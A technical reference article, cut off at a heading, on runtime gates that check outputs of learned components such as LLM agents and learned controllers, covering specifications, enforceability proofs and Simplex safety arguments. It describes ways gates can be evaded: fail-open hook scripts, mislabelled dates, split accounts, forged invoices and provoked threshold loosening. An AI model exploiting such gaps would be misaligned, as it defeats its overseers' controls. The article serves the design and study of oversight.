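# Runtime Checks on the Outputs of Learned Components: Written Rules, Inherited Competence and the Evidence

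## What a runtime gate checks and what it checks against

A runtime gate checks each output of a learned component while the system runs and determines whether that output may take effect. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than hand-written instructions, such as a neural network that steers a drone, a vision model that finds the runway in a camera image, or a language model that sends email on someone's behalf. Engineers put gates around these components because nobody can read a trained network line by line, and a good average test score doesn't show what the component will do with the next input. Long before today's models, control engineers let an untrusted, high-performance controller run only when a simpler, better-verified one was ready to take over. Gates around language models are usually called guardrails.

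Much of the design's appeal is that it separates safety from performance. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) base the safety argument on the gate, so engineers can retrain or replace the component without making the argument again, and the component affects only how well the system performs. This works only under certain conditions, the most obvious being that the component has no way around the gate. If it can reach the motor or the bank account by another route, the gate can't ensure safety, however good it is.

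### Four decisions and two errors

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one for sending email and one for transferring money. The assistant must follow three rules. It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. It must not transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

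Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent $300 to a plumber today. If it now proposes another $150, the gate allows the transfer. If it proposes $250, the total would come to $550, so the gate can block the transfer, replace it with a $200 payment that fits under the cap, or pass the proposal to a person, who may know that the invoice is for $550. Replacement leaves the plumber with a part payment that nobody decided on, even though it looks helpful. Not every system offers all four decisions. In the runtime that *Agentao* (2026) describes for tool-using language-model agents, the permission function can only allow an action, prompt a person or deny the action.

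No gate can check the cap from the proposal alone. It needs a running total for each recipient and each day, a clock that the assistant cannot influence, and a record of the transfers that actually went through, since a blocked transfer spends nothing. The revocation rule needs one remembered fact. Ordinary code can do both. The rule on personal data is of another kind, because whether a message contains personal data is a question about meaning, and there the gate has to consult a judge, typically another learned model, which returns a score that the gate compares with a threshold. So the gate around a learned component often has a second learned component inside it. (Which rules a gate could enforce even with a perfect judge is a mathematical question, and a separate one.)

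A gate's miss rate is the share of rule-breaking outputs that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it stops. Neither rate means much alone, since a gate that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. The two rates also have different denominators, which matters when violations are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 emails break the rule on personal data, a gate with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5% stops 90 of the bad emails and 495 of the good ones. About 85% of the emails it blocks are therefore acceptable.

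An error rate per output does not apply to a whole run. Wan and colleagues calculate that if a component may try again after each rejection, a 5% chance of admitting any one bad proposal becomes a 40% chance of admitting at least one of ten and a 92% chance of admitting at least one of fifty, provided the errors are independent.

The two errors, over-restriction and under-restriction, seldom do equal harm. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that over-restriction is harmful but reversible, since a person can review a blocked operation and release it, while harm from under-restriction cannot be undone. This is broadly right for email and money, but it fits a drone less well. A drone in flight has no neutral "do nothing" option, so a gate that rejects a steering command must substitute another behaviour, called the fallback.

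### What a written specification has to contain

A declared specification is an explicit, checkable statement of which outputs are acceptable, written before the component produces them. For conventional software it can often stop at data types and permitted values, but learned outputs need more. If the judge returns "no personal data, 0.93", the type is valid, but that doesn't establish what the rest of the system may conclude from the output.

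Schuler's *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* (2026) describes a doctoral project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that proposes a "seam contract" to fill this gap. A seam is the place where a learned output becomes a fact, a constraint or an action for the rule-based part of a system. The contract has four elements: a typed description of the objects that may cross the seam, a versioned bundle of constraints on their use, a runtime monitor that checks each object against the bundle, and a trace that records what the monitor checked, under which version, and what followed.

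For the email judge, the typed object would hold the label, the score, the time, the model version and a calibration identifier. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would add "unknown" to the permitted labels, so that downstream components don't treat a doubtful reading as fact. The constraint bundle holds the rules and is versioned, so if the cap drops from $500 to $400, an auditor can later tell which cap applied to each transfer.

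The data that a gate checks against must also be current. An approved list that was correct at nine is wrong at noon if the user removed a contact at eleven, and the revocation flag may be out of date within a minute. The score also needs calibration, because 0.93 means "right about 93 times in a hundred" only if someone has compared such scores with the truth on similar messages. The specification must define "similar" through conditions of validity. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, gives an unusually concrete set for a model that detects welding defects in photographs. Experts specified the acceptable image brightness, a rotation of no more than 30 degrees either way, and a shift of the piece by up to 5 millimetres. The equivalents for the email judge might be the language of the message and the kinds of attachment. Finally, the specification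 must name the fallback for a failed check, such as keeping the message as a draft and asking the user.

One more entry, which is easy to forget, is what happens when the gate itself breaks. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes scripts that users can run as checks before each tool call. On most platforms, a script that crashes or times out does not block the call unless the user sets an option to make it do so. A mistyped file path can therefore disable a policy check. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, deliberately chose the same behaviour for the gates in their experiments with an airline assistant, so that faults in the gate code would not add false blocks. That is reasonable in an experiment but would be a poor choice for a cap on bank transfers.

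A monitor cannot check all of these entries in the same way. Schuler separates properties that the monitor can check directly on each object, such as a timestamp or an explicit policy rule, from calibration and the match between training and operating data, which need statistical tests, historical records or offline validation. A single email with a score of 0.93 is not enough to determine whether the score is calibrated. Zheng and colleagues point out that writing down an assumption in any contract documents it but does not guarantee that it holds.

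The seam contract is a research proposal that has not yet been evaluated, though it can be used now as a checklist. Schuler has defined the framework and the measures but has not built the supporting toolkit or set up the two planned test scenarios, a simulated perception pipeline and a language-model assistant working under company policies. There are therefore no figures on whether seam contracts catch more violations than ordinary schemas and hand-written checks, or on how much slowdown and extra work they cause.

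The contract in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) lists a class of acceptable outcomes that includes qualified abstentions and escalations, so an assistant that declines to send a doubtful email and asks the user has fulfilled it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) divides rules into hard and soft and tolerates a breach of a soft rule if a corrective action follows within a bounded time. All three of the assistant's rules would have to be hard, since it cannot unsend an email. Automatic recovery is also a security risk if it works by loosening a threshold. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* warns that an adversary who can provoke violations could use them to make the gate less strict.

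### Inherited competence

Even a complete contract leaves out most of the assistant's job. No rule in it requires the assistant to pay the right plumber, read the invoice correctly or notice that it paid the same bill last week, but the user still relies on it to do so. Inherited competence is what people rely on a component or system to do because of its training, its predecessor or its fallback, without a written rule requiring it. The literature has no standard definition of the term, so this reference uses its own.

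Rules are missing partly because machine learning is useful precisely where people can collect examples of the behaviour they want but cannot describe it exactly, as Rob Ashmore observed in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019). In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) go further, saying that in most cases engineers use learned models because they cannot fully specify the domain of operation. If that is right, using learned models means relying on them to some extent without a written rule.

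The first source of inherited competence is the set of conditions the component was trained for. If the email judge was trained on English business letters and receives a Hungarian message containing a patient number, it will still return a score, but its record on English letters is no longer a reason to trust that score. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to automated driving. They rate a planner's competence in a traffic scene by how often similar scenes occur in its training data, and lower the rating for complex scenes. A busy roundabout that rarely appears in the training data gets a low rating, whatever path the planner proposes.

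A component can also inherit its standing from the version or system it replaces. When a company moves its assistant to a newer language model, users expect the new one to handle whatever the old one did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested that expectation on models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one of the prompts, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise overall accuracy while individual cases get worse, so a better average can conceal such losses.

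The remaining source is the fallback. People accept a less certain component because something safer can take over, but they seldom check that it is still available. If the assistant's doubtful messages go to a colleague for review, nobody reviews them while that colleague is on holiday. Returning to an earlier version has a similar weakness. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, a study of robots that keep learning after release, that a rollback restores the old parameters, whose competence depends on surroundings that may have changed since.

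Several established terms cover part of what inherited competence means. Aviation and automotive engineers use "operational design domain" for the operating conditions under which a component is designed to function. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) defines a "competence envelope" as the region of conditions in which a model's predictions are reliable and the explanations given for them are faithful. *CAML*, the programme on competency-aware machine learning at the American defence research agency DARPA, starts from the observation that systems which do well in familiar contexts cannot report how complete their training is for a given task. These terms centre on operating conditions and training. Inherited competence is a useful wider term because a replaced version and an untested fallback also raise the question of whether the reason for relying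 on them still holds. A gate that tests inherited competence checks whether that reason holds for the component in its current situation, so it may reject an output that happens to be right.

### Where the two standards disagree

Suppose the user has two contacts called Novak and the assistant pays $200 to the wrong one. The amount is under the cap, no personal data has left the account, and access is still valid. A gate that tests the three rules will allow the payment, and this won't raise its miss rate, which counts only broken rules.

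Qin and colleagues tested a shield, a gate that screened each movement command of a simulated robot arm. It cut rule violations by 98 to 100% on five tasks, but task success was zero. The shield had been discarding whole commands, so the arm broke few rules because it stood still. The researchers had scored the shield only on violations, so the result at first looked nearly perfect.

The same experiment also shows the opposite disagreement. One rule kept the arm out of a small zone around the centre of the workspace, and the code widened that zone by 8 centimetres on every side. The arm had to pass through the widened zone, so a competent movement would have broken the rule. Reddy and colleagues saw a milder case among the gates for their airline assistant. One gate, which stopped cancellations that the fare rules forbid, was right all 161 times it fired. Another had a precision of 5%, so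 about nineteen in twenty of its rejections were mistaken.

Careful drafting helps up to a point. Ashmore's example is the requirement that an aircraft's thrust reversers work only on the ground. Engineers might define "on the ground" as weight on both main wheels, but that test fails if a switch is damaged. They might then accept weight on one wheel if it is also turning, but a wheel can slide without turning on a wet runway, and the aircraft may touch down on one side first in a crosswind. Each version excludes some good landings. As *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) puts it, a checked step "does not supply a legitimate specification", so a rule can be checked exactly at every step and still be the wrong rule.

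How much this matters depends on the rule. For the transfer cap and the revocation of access, the written rule closely matches what the user wants, and a test of competence would add little to enforcement. For the choice of payee, almost no rule can be written, so the user depends almost entirely on competence. The ban on sending personal data falls in between because the rule is clear, but the gate can apply it only as well as its judge can recognize personal data.

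### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every output the component could produce, including those no tester thought of. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of a violation, and the same limit holds even if someone swaps the component for a hostile one mid-run. The limit depends on assumptions, including that nothing bypasses the gate and that the fallback does what its designers certified. Proof is least useful for inherited competence, where there is usually no written property to prove. The fallback can be an exception, because engineers can keep it simple enough to verify.

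Controlled experiments compare the same system with and without the gate. They matter because a block changes what the component does next. Ray constructs two systems whose judges make identical errors and that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Only a closed-loop test, in which the gate's decisions take effect, can distinguish them.

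Benchmarks test many gates on the same set of cases, which lets readers compare the gates' miss and false-block rates. These rates are specific to that set of cases, and when the cases are fixed in advance, the benchmark does not measure how the component reacts to a block.

Records from daily use can show how often a gate fires on real work, how often people overrule it and how much the interruptions disrupt work. They are much weaker evidence about the violations it misses. In the airline tests without gates, Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error, so an operator would have seen no errors in the transcript. Similarly, a gate's log lists what the gate stopped, but a violation that got through looks like any other approved action until somebody finds the damage.

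## Proofs of which written rules a gate can enforce

Some written rules cannot be enforced by any gate, even one with a perfect judge. To prove which ones, theorists describe a run of a system as a trace, the sequence of actions it takes. A trace of the email and payments assistant might begin with an email to the plumber, a transfer of $300 and an email to the user. A rule divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Traces can be infinite, because a running system has no agreed last step, but at any moment a gate can check only the finite part of the trace so far, called a prefix.

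A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at some finite point in a run and nothing afterwards can undo it. The run up to that point is called a bad prefix. For example, if the user revokes access and the assistant then sends an email, nothing it does later undoes the breach. Formally, let P be the set of acceptable infinite traces. P is a safety property if, for every trace x outside P, there is a number n such that the first n actions of x, followed by any actions at all, give a trace outside P. The assistant's rules on personal data, the daily cap and revocation are all safety properties.

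Suppose the user adds a fourth rule, that the assistant must eventually confirm every payment. This rule is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of behaviour proves a violation. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the assistant may still confirm it on the next step.

### Monitors with three verdicts

The field of runtime verification turns such rules into monitors automatically. Engineers often write the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step, and F p means that p holds at some step. The formula p U q means that q happens eventually and p holds at every step until then.

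An LTL formula is true or false of a whole infinite trace, but a monitor has only a prefix. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) therefore gives the monitor three verdicts: "true" if every continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In its example, starting a thread in a C++ program before initialisation has finished can cause faults, so the rule is (not spawn) U init. The verdict is inconclusive until one of these events happens. It becomes false if a thread starts first and true if initialisation finishes first. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that a true or false verdict never changes, so the monitor can stop once it reaches one.

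To build the monitor, the algorithm constructs two automata, one accepting the infinite traces that satisfy the formula and the other accepting those that violate it. In each, it finds the dead states, from which the automaton can accept no infinite trace. If a prefix leads only to dead states in the first automaton, no continuation can satisfy the formula and the verdict is false. If it leads only to dead states in the second, no continuation can violate the formula and the verdict is true. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. The algorithm then combines the two automata into one deterministic machine and merges equivalent states, which produces the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula. This monitor reaches each verdict at the earliest possible step. Its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but for formulas from real specifications Bauer and colleagues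 found that the number of states was in the same range as the formula's length.

Some formulas never yield a verdict. G F p requires p to happen infinitely often, and every finite prefix has both a continuation that satisfies this and one that violates it. The fourth rule, G (pay → F confirm), has the same problem, as did 43 of the 97 usable LTL formulas in a published collection of specifications. Each of the 43 produced a monitor with a single state that always reports "inconclusive".

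A gate may be unable to enforce a formula even when a monitor can reach a verdict on it. For example, a monitor can confirm "The assistant sends the monthly report at some point" as soon as the report goes out, but no single proposal ever breaks this rule, so a gate has nothing to block.

### Gates that can only halt the run

The first exact limit on enforcement came from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes only one run, so the rule must classify each run on its own. The monitor cannot observe future steps, so it must stop an unacceptable prefix even if later steps would have made the run acceptable. Any rejection must also happen after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these three conditions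 is a safety property.

The condition about single runs excludes rules against revealing information. Suppose the assistant reads a medical file and then answers a colleague's question with "yes". Whether that answer reveals the diagnosis depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had been different, and a single run does not contain that information. A monitor can enforce only a stricter substitute, such as Schneider's example "no Send after FileRead". This rule needs an automaton with two states, before and after the first file is read, and the second state permits no messages. It prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless email for the rest of the run.

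Halting cannot enforce every safety property, either. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. Halting does work if the limit is a number of execution steps instead. By the same reasoning, no gate can make the assistant confirm each payment within an hour. A gate can enforce a rule against taking any other action between a payment and its confirmation, but the assistant could comply by doing nothing after the payment.

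*VIGIL* (2026) describes its monitor for language-model agents as part of Schneider's line of work. The monitor checks rules such as "this action only after that guard". On a recorded finite trace, such a rule expands into a logical formula without quantifiers, so the monitor can make each decision with one query to an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a logical formula, including any arithmetic in it, can be satisfied.

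### Gates that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. The monitor suppresses each doubtful action, and the program continues as if the action had gone through. Once the withheld actions complete an acceptable sequence, the monitor releases them all, much as a database handles a transaction.

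An edit automaton can enforce the fourth rule by withholding the payment and releasing it, along with the confirmation, only once the assistant confirms it. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique enforces every renewal property, provided that a computer can check finite runs against the rule and the rule permits doing nothing. A renewal property is a rule under which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some other rules, such as "any run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

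Whether the fourth rule is a renewal property depends on its wording. If one confirmation covers all earlier payments, it is a renewal property, because every acceptable run with infinitely many payments keeps returning to a point where nothing is outstanding. If each payment needs its own confirmation, the assistant might pay invoice 1, pay invoice 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on without end. This run is acceptable because every payment is eventually confirmed, but after the first step some payment is always outstanding. An edit automaton that waits until nothing is outstanding would wait for ever. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point with resources that a program must close after opening them.

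The technique is also limited to actions that a monitor can pretend to carry out. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. Nobody can reply until the email has actually been sent. Much of what a tool-using assistant does is like this.

### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Ray starts from that limitation. The gate in Ray's model receives one proposed action at a time and decides on it before it takes effect, based on the history of actions that did take effect. It cannot retract an action it has allowed.

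Such a gate enforces a rule if it is sound and transparent, two requirements from earlier work on enforcement. It is sound if the actions that take effect obey the rule whatever the component proposes. It is transparent if, whenever all the component's proposals obey the rule, the gate lets them through unchanged and at once. Transparency rules out a gate that blocks everything. Ray's gate differs from an edit automaton in that it must decide immediately, while an edit automaton may hold a compliant payment for a week as long as it eventually releases it.

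By Ray's Theorem 1, a deterministic gate can enforce a rule that permits at least one trace if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell good prefixes from bad ones. The memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers that store data such as a name, and counters, which the gate may keep separately for each recipient.

One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs an automaton that recognizes good prefixes, and it blocks exactly those proposals that would complete a bad prefix. A blocked proposal has no outside effect, so the history stays good. A component that obeys the rule never proposes a bad step, so the gate never interferes with it.

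For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some unacceptable trace has no bad prefix, such as a payment followed by endless emails and no confirmation. Suppose a component proposes this trace one action at a time. At every step, the actions so far are also the beginning of some acceptable trace, because a confirmation could come next. Transparency requires the gate to allow acceptable traces, so it must allow the payment and every email. The gate therefore allows the whole unacceptable trace, which contradicts soundness.

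Ray's formal definition of soundness needs a small change for this argument to work. It requires only that the history never contain a bad prefix. The fourth rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would count as sound. The proof works if soundness requires an infinite history to satisfy the rule, which is how Ligatti and colleagues define it.

Ray shows that letting a gate replace a proposal with another action does not allow it to enforce any more rules, although a safe replacement may inconvenience the user less than a block. Letting the gate decide at random does not allow it to enforce more rules either. The theorem covers a gate that passes proposals to a person only if that person always returns a safe action, and Ray makes no claim about people who make mistakes.

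An engineer who needs the fourth rule therefore has to change the rule or the tool. The rule could become "no payment without a prior confirmation", a safety property that a gate can enforce by remembering one fact per payment. Alternatively, the bank could hold each payment in escrow until the assistant confirms it. This restores the ability to delay payments, which an edit automaton relies on.

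### The transfer cap as a counter automaton

The daily cap illustrates the recipe. The gate keeps a running total s for each recipient on each day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a transfer of v dollars, the gate checks whether s + v exceeds the cap c. If it does, the transfer would complete a bad prefix, so the gate blocks it. Otherwise the gate allows the transfer and adds v to s. With a cap of $500, a sequence of proposals might go as follows.

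| Proposal | Counter before | Test | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to the plumber, Monday | 0 | 300 ≤ 500 | Allow | 300 |
| $250 to the plumber, Monday | 300 | 550 > 500 | Block | 300 |
| $400 to the electrician, Monday | 0 | 400 ≤ 500 | Allow | 400 |
| $200 to the plumber, Monday | 300 | 500 ≤ 500 | Allow | 500 |
| $1 to the plumber, Monday | 500 | 501 > 500 | Block | 500 |
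| $250 to the plumber, Tuesday | 0 | 250 ≤ 500 | Allow | 250 |

The plumber's counter stays at 300 after the gate blocks the $250 payment. If the gate had added the blocked amount, the counter would have reached 550 and the later $200 payment would have failed the test. That would violate transparency, because only the $300 payment to the plumber and the $400 payment to the electrician have taken effect. The history is therefore the same as in a run where nobody proposed the $250 payment, and in that run the $200 payment is acceptable. One of Schneider's halting monitors would instead have ended the run at the second proposal, and the electrician would not have been paid.

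The automaton keeps a separate counter for each pair of recipient and day, so Tuesday's transfer starts a new counter, and the automaton never has to subtract from a counter or reset it at midnight. The day must come from the trusted clock, because otherwise the assistant could label a Monday transfer "Tuesday" and use two days' caps on Monday.

The gate for the revocation rule stores only one fact, a flag that makes every later send a bad step. The gates for the two rules can run side by side. Schneider showed that several monitors in tandem enforce the conjunction of their rules, so engineers can write and review each one separately.

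### Checking a rule set before it runs

Enforcing a rule one step at a time is easier than predicting what it will do. A basic question for anyone writing a rule set is whether it can ever fire. For example, a revocation rule will never block anything if it tests a flag that nothing sets.

Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. The proof uses the two-counter machine, a simple computer described by Marvin Minsky. Its program is a numbered list of instructions of three kinds. The first adds 1 to a counter and jumps to another line. The second jumps to one line if a counter is zero, and otherwise subtracts 1 from the counter and jumps to a different line. The third halts the machine. No algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it halts.

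Ray converts any such program into a rule set that stores the current line and the two counters. Each action, called "tick", carries out one instruction. The halt line is the forbidden state, so some sequence of actions breaks the rules if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a rule set can be broken would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A gate can still enforce these rules easily, because it only has to carry out one instruction at a time and check whether the program has reached the halt line.

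The question becomes decidable again for a restricted class of rules in which counters only go up and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. A rule about recipients may use only the counter of the recipient named in the action. This class includes everyday rules such as caps, rate limits, revocation and "log in before access". It excludes caps that subtract refunds from the running total. It also excludes rules that compare two counters, which can make the question undecidable again.

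Two simplifications make the analysis finite. First, totals are in whole dollars and never decrease, so with a $500 cap, every total above 500 can be treated as 501, which leaves 502 possible values, from 0 to 501. Second, recipients do not affect one another, so the analysis needs to follow only one of them, because if a recipient can exceed the cap in a run with many recipients, the same transfers to that recipient alone would also exceed it.

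Ray shows that the problem is then in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. The running time may still grow exponentially. Adding one digit to the cap makes the rule barely longer but multiplies the number of possible totals by about ten.

It can be possible to prove properties of a particular rule set even though the general problem is undecidable. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, has a benchmark policy of 24 rules plus many allowlists and exemptions for file paths, enough that a drafting error could go unnoticed. Its developers had a language model look for either a counterexample or a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The resulting theorem establishes that, in an abstract model of the system, seven safety invariants hold for every finite sequence of actions the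 policy allows. Engineers who want such a guarantee still have to identify the right invariants to prove.

### When the gate misreads a predicate

All these theorems assume a correct answer to each predicate, which is a yes-or-no question about an action, such as "is this a transfer?" or "does this text contain personal data?". Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that these answers come from outside.

That is a substantial assumption even for simple predicates. The cap works only if the gate can recognize that two payments go to the same recipient. If the plumber has two bank accounts and the gate identifies recipients by account number, the assistant can send $500 to each. Schneider raised the problem for the rule "no Send after FileRead", which works only if the Send predicate covers every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For the assistant,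 the hidden ways include calendar invitations, shared documents and the reference line of a bank transfer, any of which could carry a patient's number past a gate that checks only emails.

A well-defined predicate can also fail because the record of events is faulty. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, developed a logic to work out which rules a monitor can still check when events are lost, repeated, swapped or corrupted on their way to it. They mention messages from a Mars mission that arrive out of order and gaps in drone telemetry that cause false readings. For the assistant, which faults matter depends on the rule. Swapping two of Monday's transfers leaves the day's total unchanged, but losing one lets the assistant overspend, and counting one twice makes the gate block transfers that fit under the cap. Repeated events don't affect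 the revocation rule, but if a revocation is swapped with the email sent just after it, the record no longer shows the violation.

An attacker may cause such faults on purpose. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and time limits, and found that the more discriminating rules depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to. For example, if a rule permits payments only to accounts that appeared in an earlier invoice, an attacker can satisfy it with a forged invoice. The study therefore treats reliable records of where each piece of data came from as a prerequisite for rules that depend on history.

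The assumption fails outright for "contains personal data", because the gate has only a learned judge's estimate. Soundness covers every possible sequence of proposals, so a single email that the judge wrongly clears breaks it, and a single harmless email that the judge wrongly flags breaks transparency. If the judge always gives the same answer for the same message and history, the theorem still applies to a different rule: the assistant never emails an unapproved recipient a message that the judge has flagged. A gate can enforce that rule perfectly, but the proof doesn't show how often flagged messages contain personal data. Ray treats that question separately, with statistical theorems.

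## Proofs of safety for gated controllers

A gate has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable, because a moving car keeps moving whatever the gate blocks. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the allowed set, meaning the states that break no rule, because it has not hit anything, but it is not in a safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

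A safe set is a part of the allowed set that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once inside. Mathematicians call such a set forward invariant. Most safety proofs for gated controllers have the same outline. Engineers find a set that some controller can make forward invariant, and the gate admits only actions that keep the system in it. The methods differ in how engineers find the set and what the gate does near its edge.

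### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler fallback that engineers have verified, and a switching rule that determines at each step which of the two controls the system. Zheng and colleagues propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots built with foundation models.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to explain the idea. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not a faster, more complicated program. They run the fast program under a timer, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. One pass through the result shows whether it is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the system runs bubble sort instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and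 the user never waits much longer than the timer's limit plus the time bubble sort takes.

A control command is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering angle is the correct one. Simplex therefore checks something weaker, namely whether the fallback could still recover after the command has taken effect. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state this condition exactly. A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Let R be the set of recoverable states. The gate must hand control to the fallback if the proposed command could

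- lead to an unsafe state at any time during the next step, or
- leave the system outside R at the end of that step.

The first clause covers cases such as a drone that hits a branch partway through a step but ends the step in open air.

The proof is by induction. Suppose a step begins in R. If the command passes the test, the step is safe and ends in R. If it fails, the fallback takes over from a state in R, and by definition it can keep the system safe from there. Either way, the next step begins in R. The proof does not depend on how the controller chose its command, so it holds for a neural network, a human pilot or a random number generator.

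### A car approaching an obstacle

If a car's fallback is to brake at 8 m/s², it needs v²/16 metres to stop from speed v, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. If the controller proposes to accelerate from 20 m/s at 3 m/s² for one control step of 0.1 s, the car would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m and reach 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 20.3²/16 = 25.76 m to stop. The gate can therefore allow the acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 27.77 m away.

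| Distance now | Distance after accelerating | Needed to stop from 20.3 m/s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 27.99 m | 25.76 m | Allow |
| 27 m | 24.99 m | 25.76 m | Refuse and brake |

At 27 m the car can still stop with 2 m to spare. A gate that tested only the current state would allow the acceleration, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s even if it braked fully afterwards. Holding a steady 20 m/s for one step would just pass the full test, since the car would end the step 25 m from the obstacle and need 25 m to stop.

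Designers often use a coarser rule. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes shrinking R by a margin that covers the largest possible change in one step, and switching whenever the current state lies outside the smaller region. Such a gate would brake hard at 27 m even if the controller had proposed to slow down. The rule is quick to compute but has a higher false-block rate.

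For the car, school physics gives R exactly. For a power grid or an aircraft, engineers can usually prove only that some smaller region is recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this description of the fallback's reach is the limiting factor for the switching rule. Damare and colleagues describe the region for a small power grid with a neural voltage controller. They use a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state. Once h is positive, the fallback keeps it positive. Their gate predicts the value of h one step ahead, subtracts an upper bound on the prediction error, and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. It also switches near the limits of the grid's operating range, where the error bound might not hold.

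Handing control back is also awkward. Under full braking the car keeps its 2 m margin, and after 0.8 s, when it has slowed to 13.6 m/s, the gate would again allow one step of acceleration. That step would use up nearly all of the margin, so the gate would block the next one and the car would jerk. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this by keeping the fallback in control for a minimum time, until it has stabilised the system.

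The gate designed by Damare and colleagues returns control once h is large compared with its rate of change, and they regard this rule as having no effect on safety. That is true only if the gate also tests the controller's first command after the return, and their written decision rule omits that test. In the car, h could be the spare distance, which stays constant under full braking. If the gate measured the rate of change while braking, it could return control at 27 m to a controller that still commanded acceleration.

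### What the system inherits from the fallback

The fallback's ability to recover is a form of inherited competence, and Simplex is unusual in making it a condition that the gate can calculate at every step. The whole system inherits exactly the guarantees engineers proved for the fallback, from the states their proof covers. If braking provably avoids stationary obstacles, a car with a learned controller behind the gate avoids them too. But a proof about stationary obstacles gives no protection against a truck approaching from behind.

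Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. Confidence in the secondary controller rests partly on the 747's service record, which is good evidence but does not prove that the controller will work safely on the 777.

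Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Only the safety claim is proved. The system gains the second algorithm's features only while its commands pass the gate's check, and no proof limits how often they fail. If the controller always proposes to accelerate towards the obstacle, the car will mostly brake. Even a good controller can perform worse than its test scores suggest. Those scores come from runs in which its own commands took effect, and once the gate replaces some of them, the car may reach situations that those runs never included.

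### Shields computed as games

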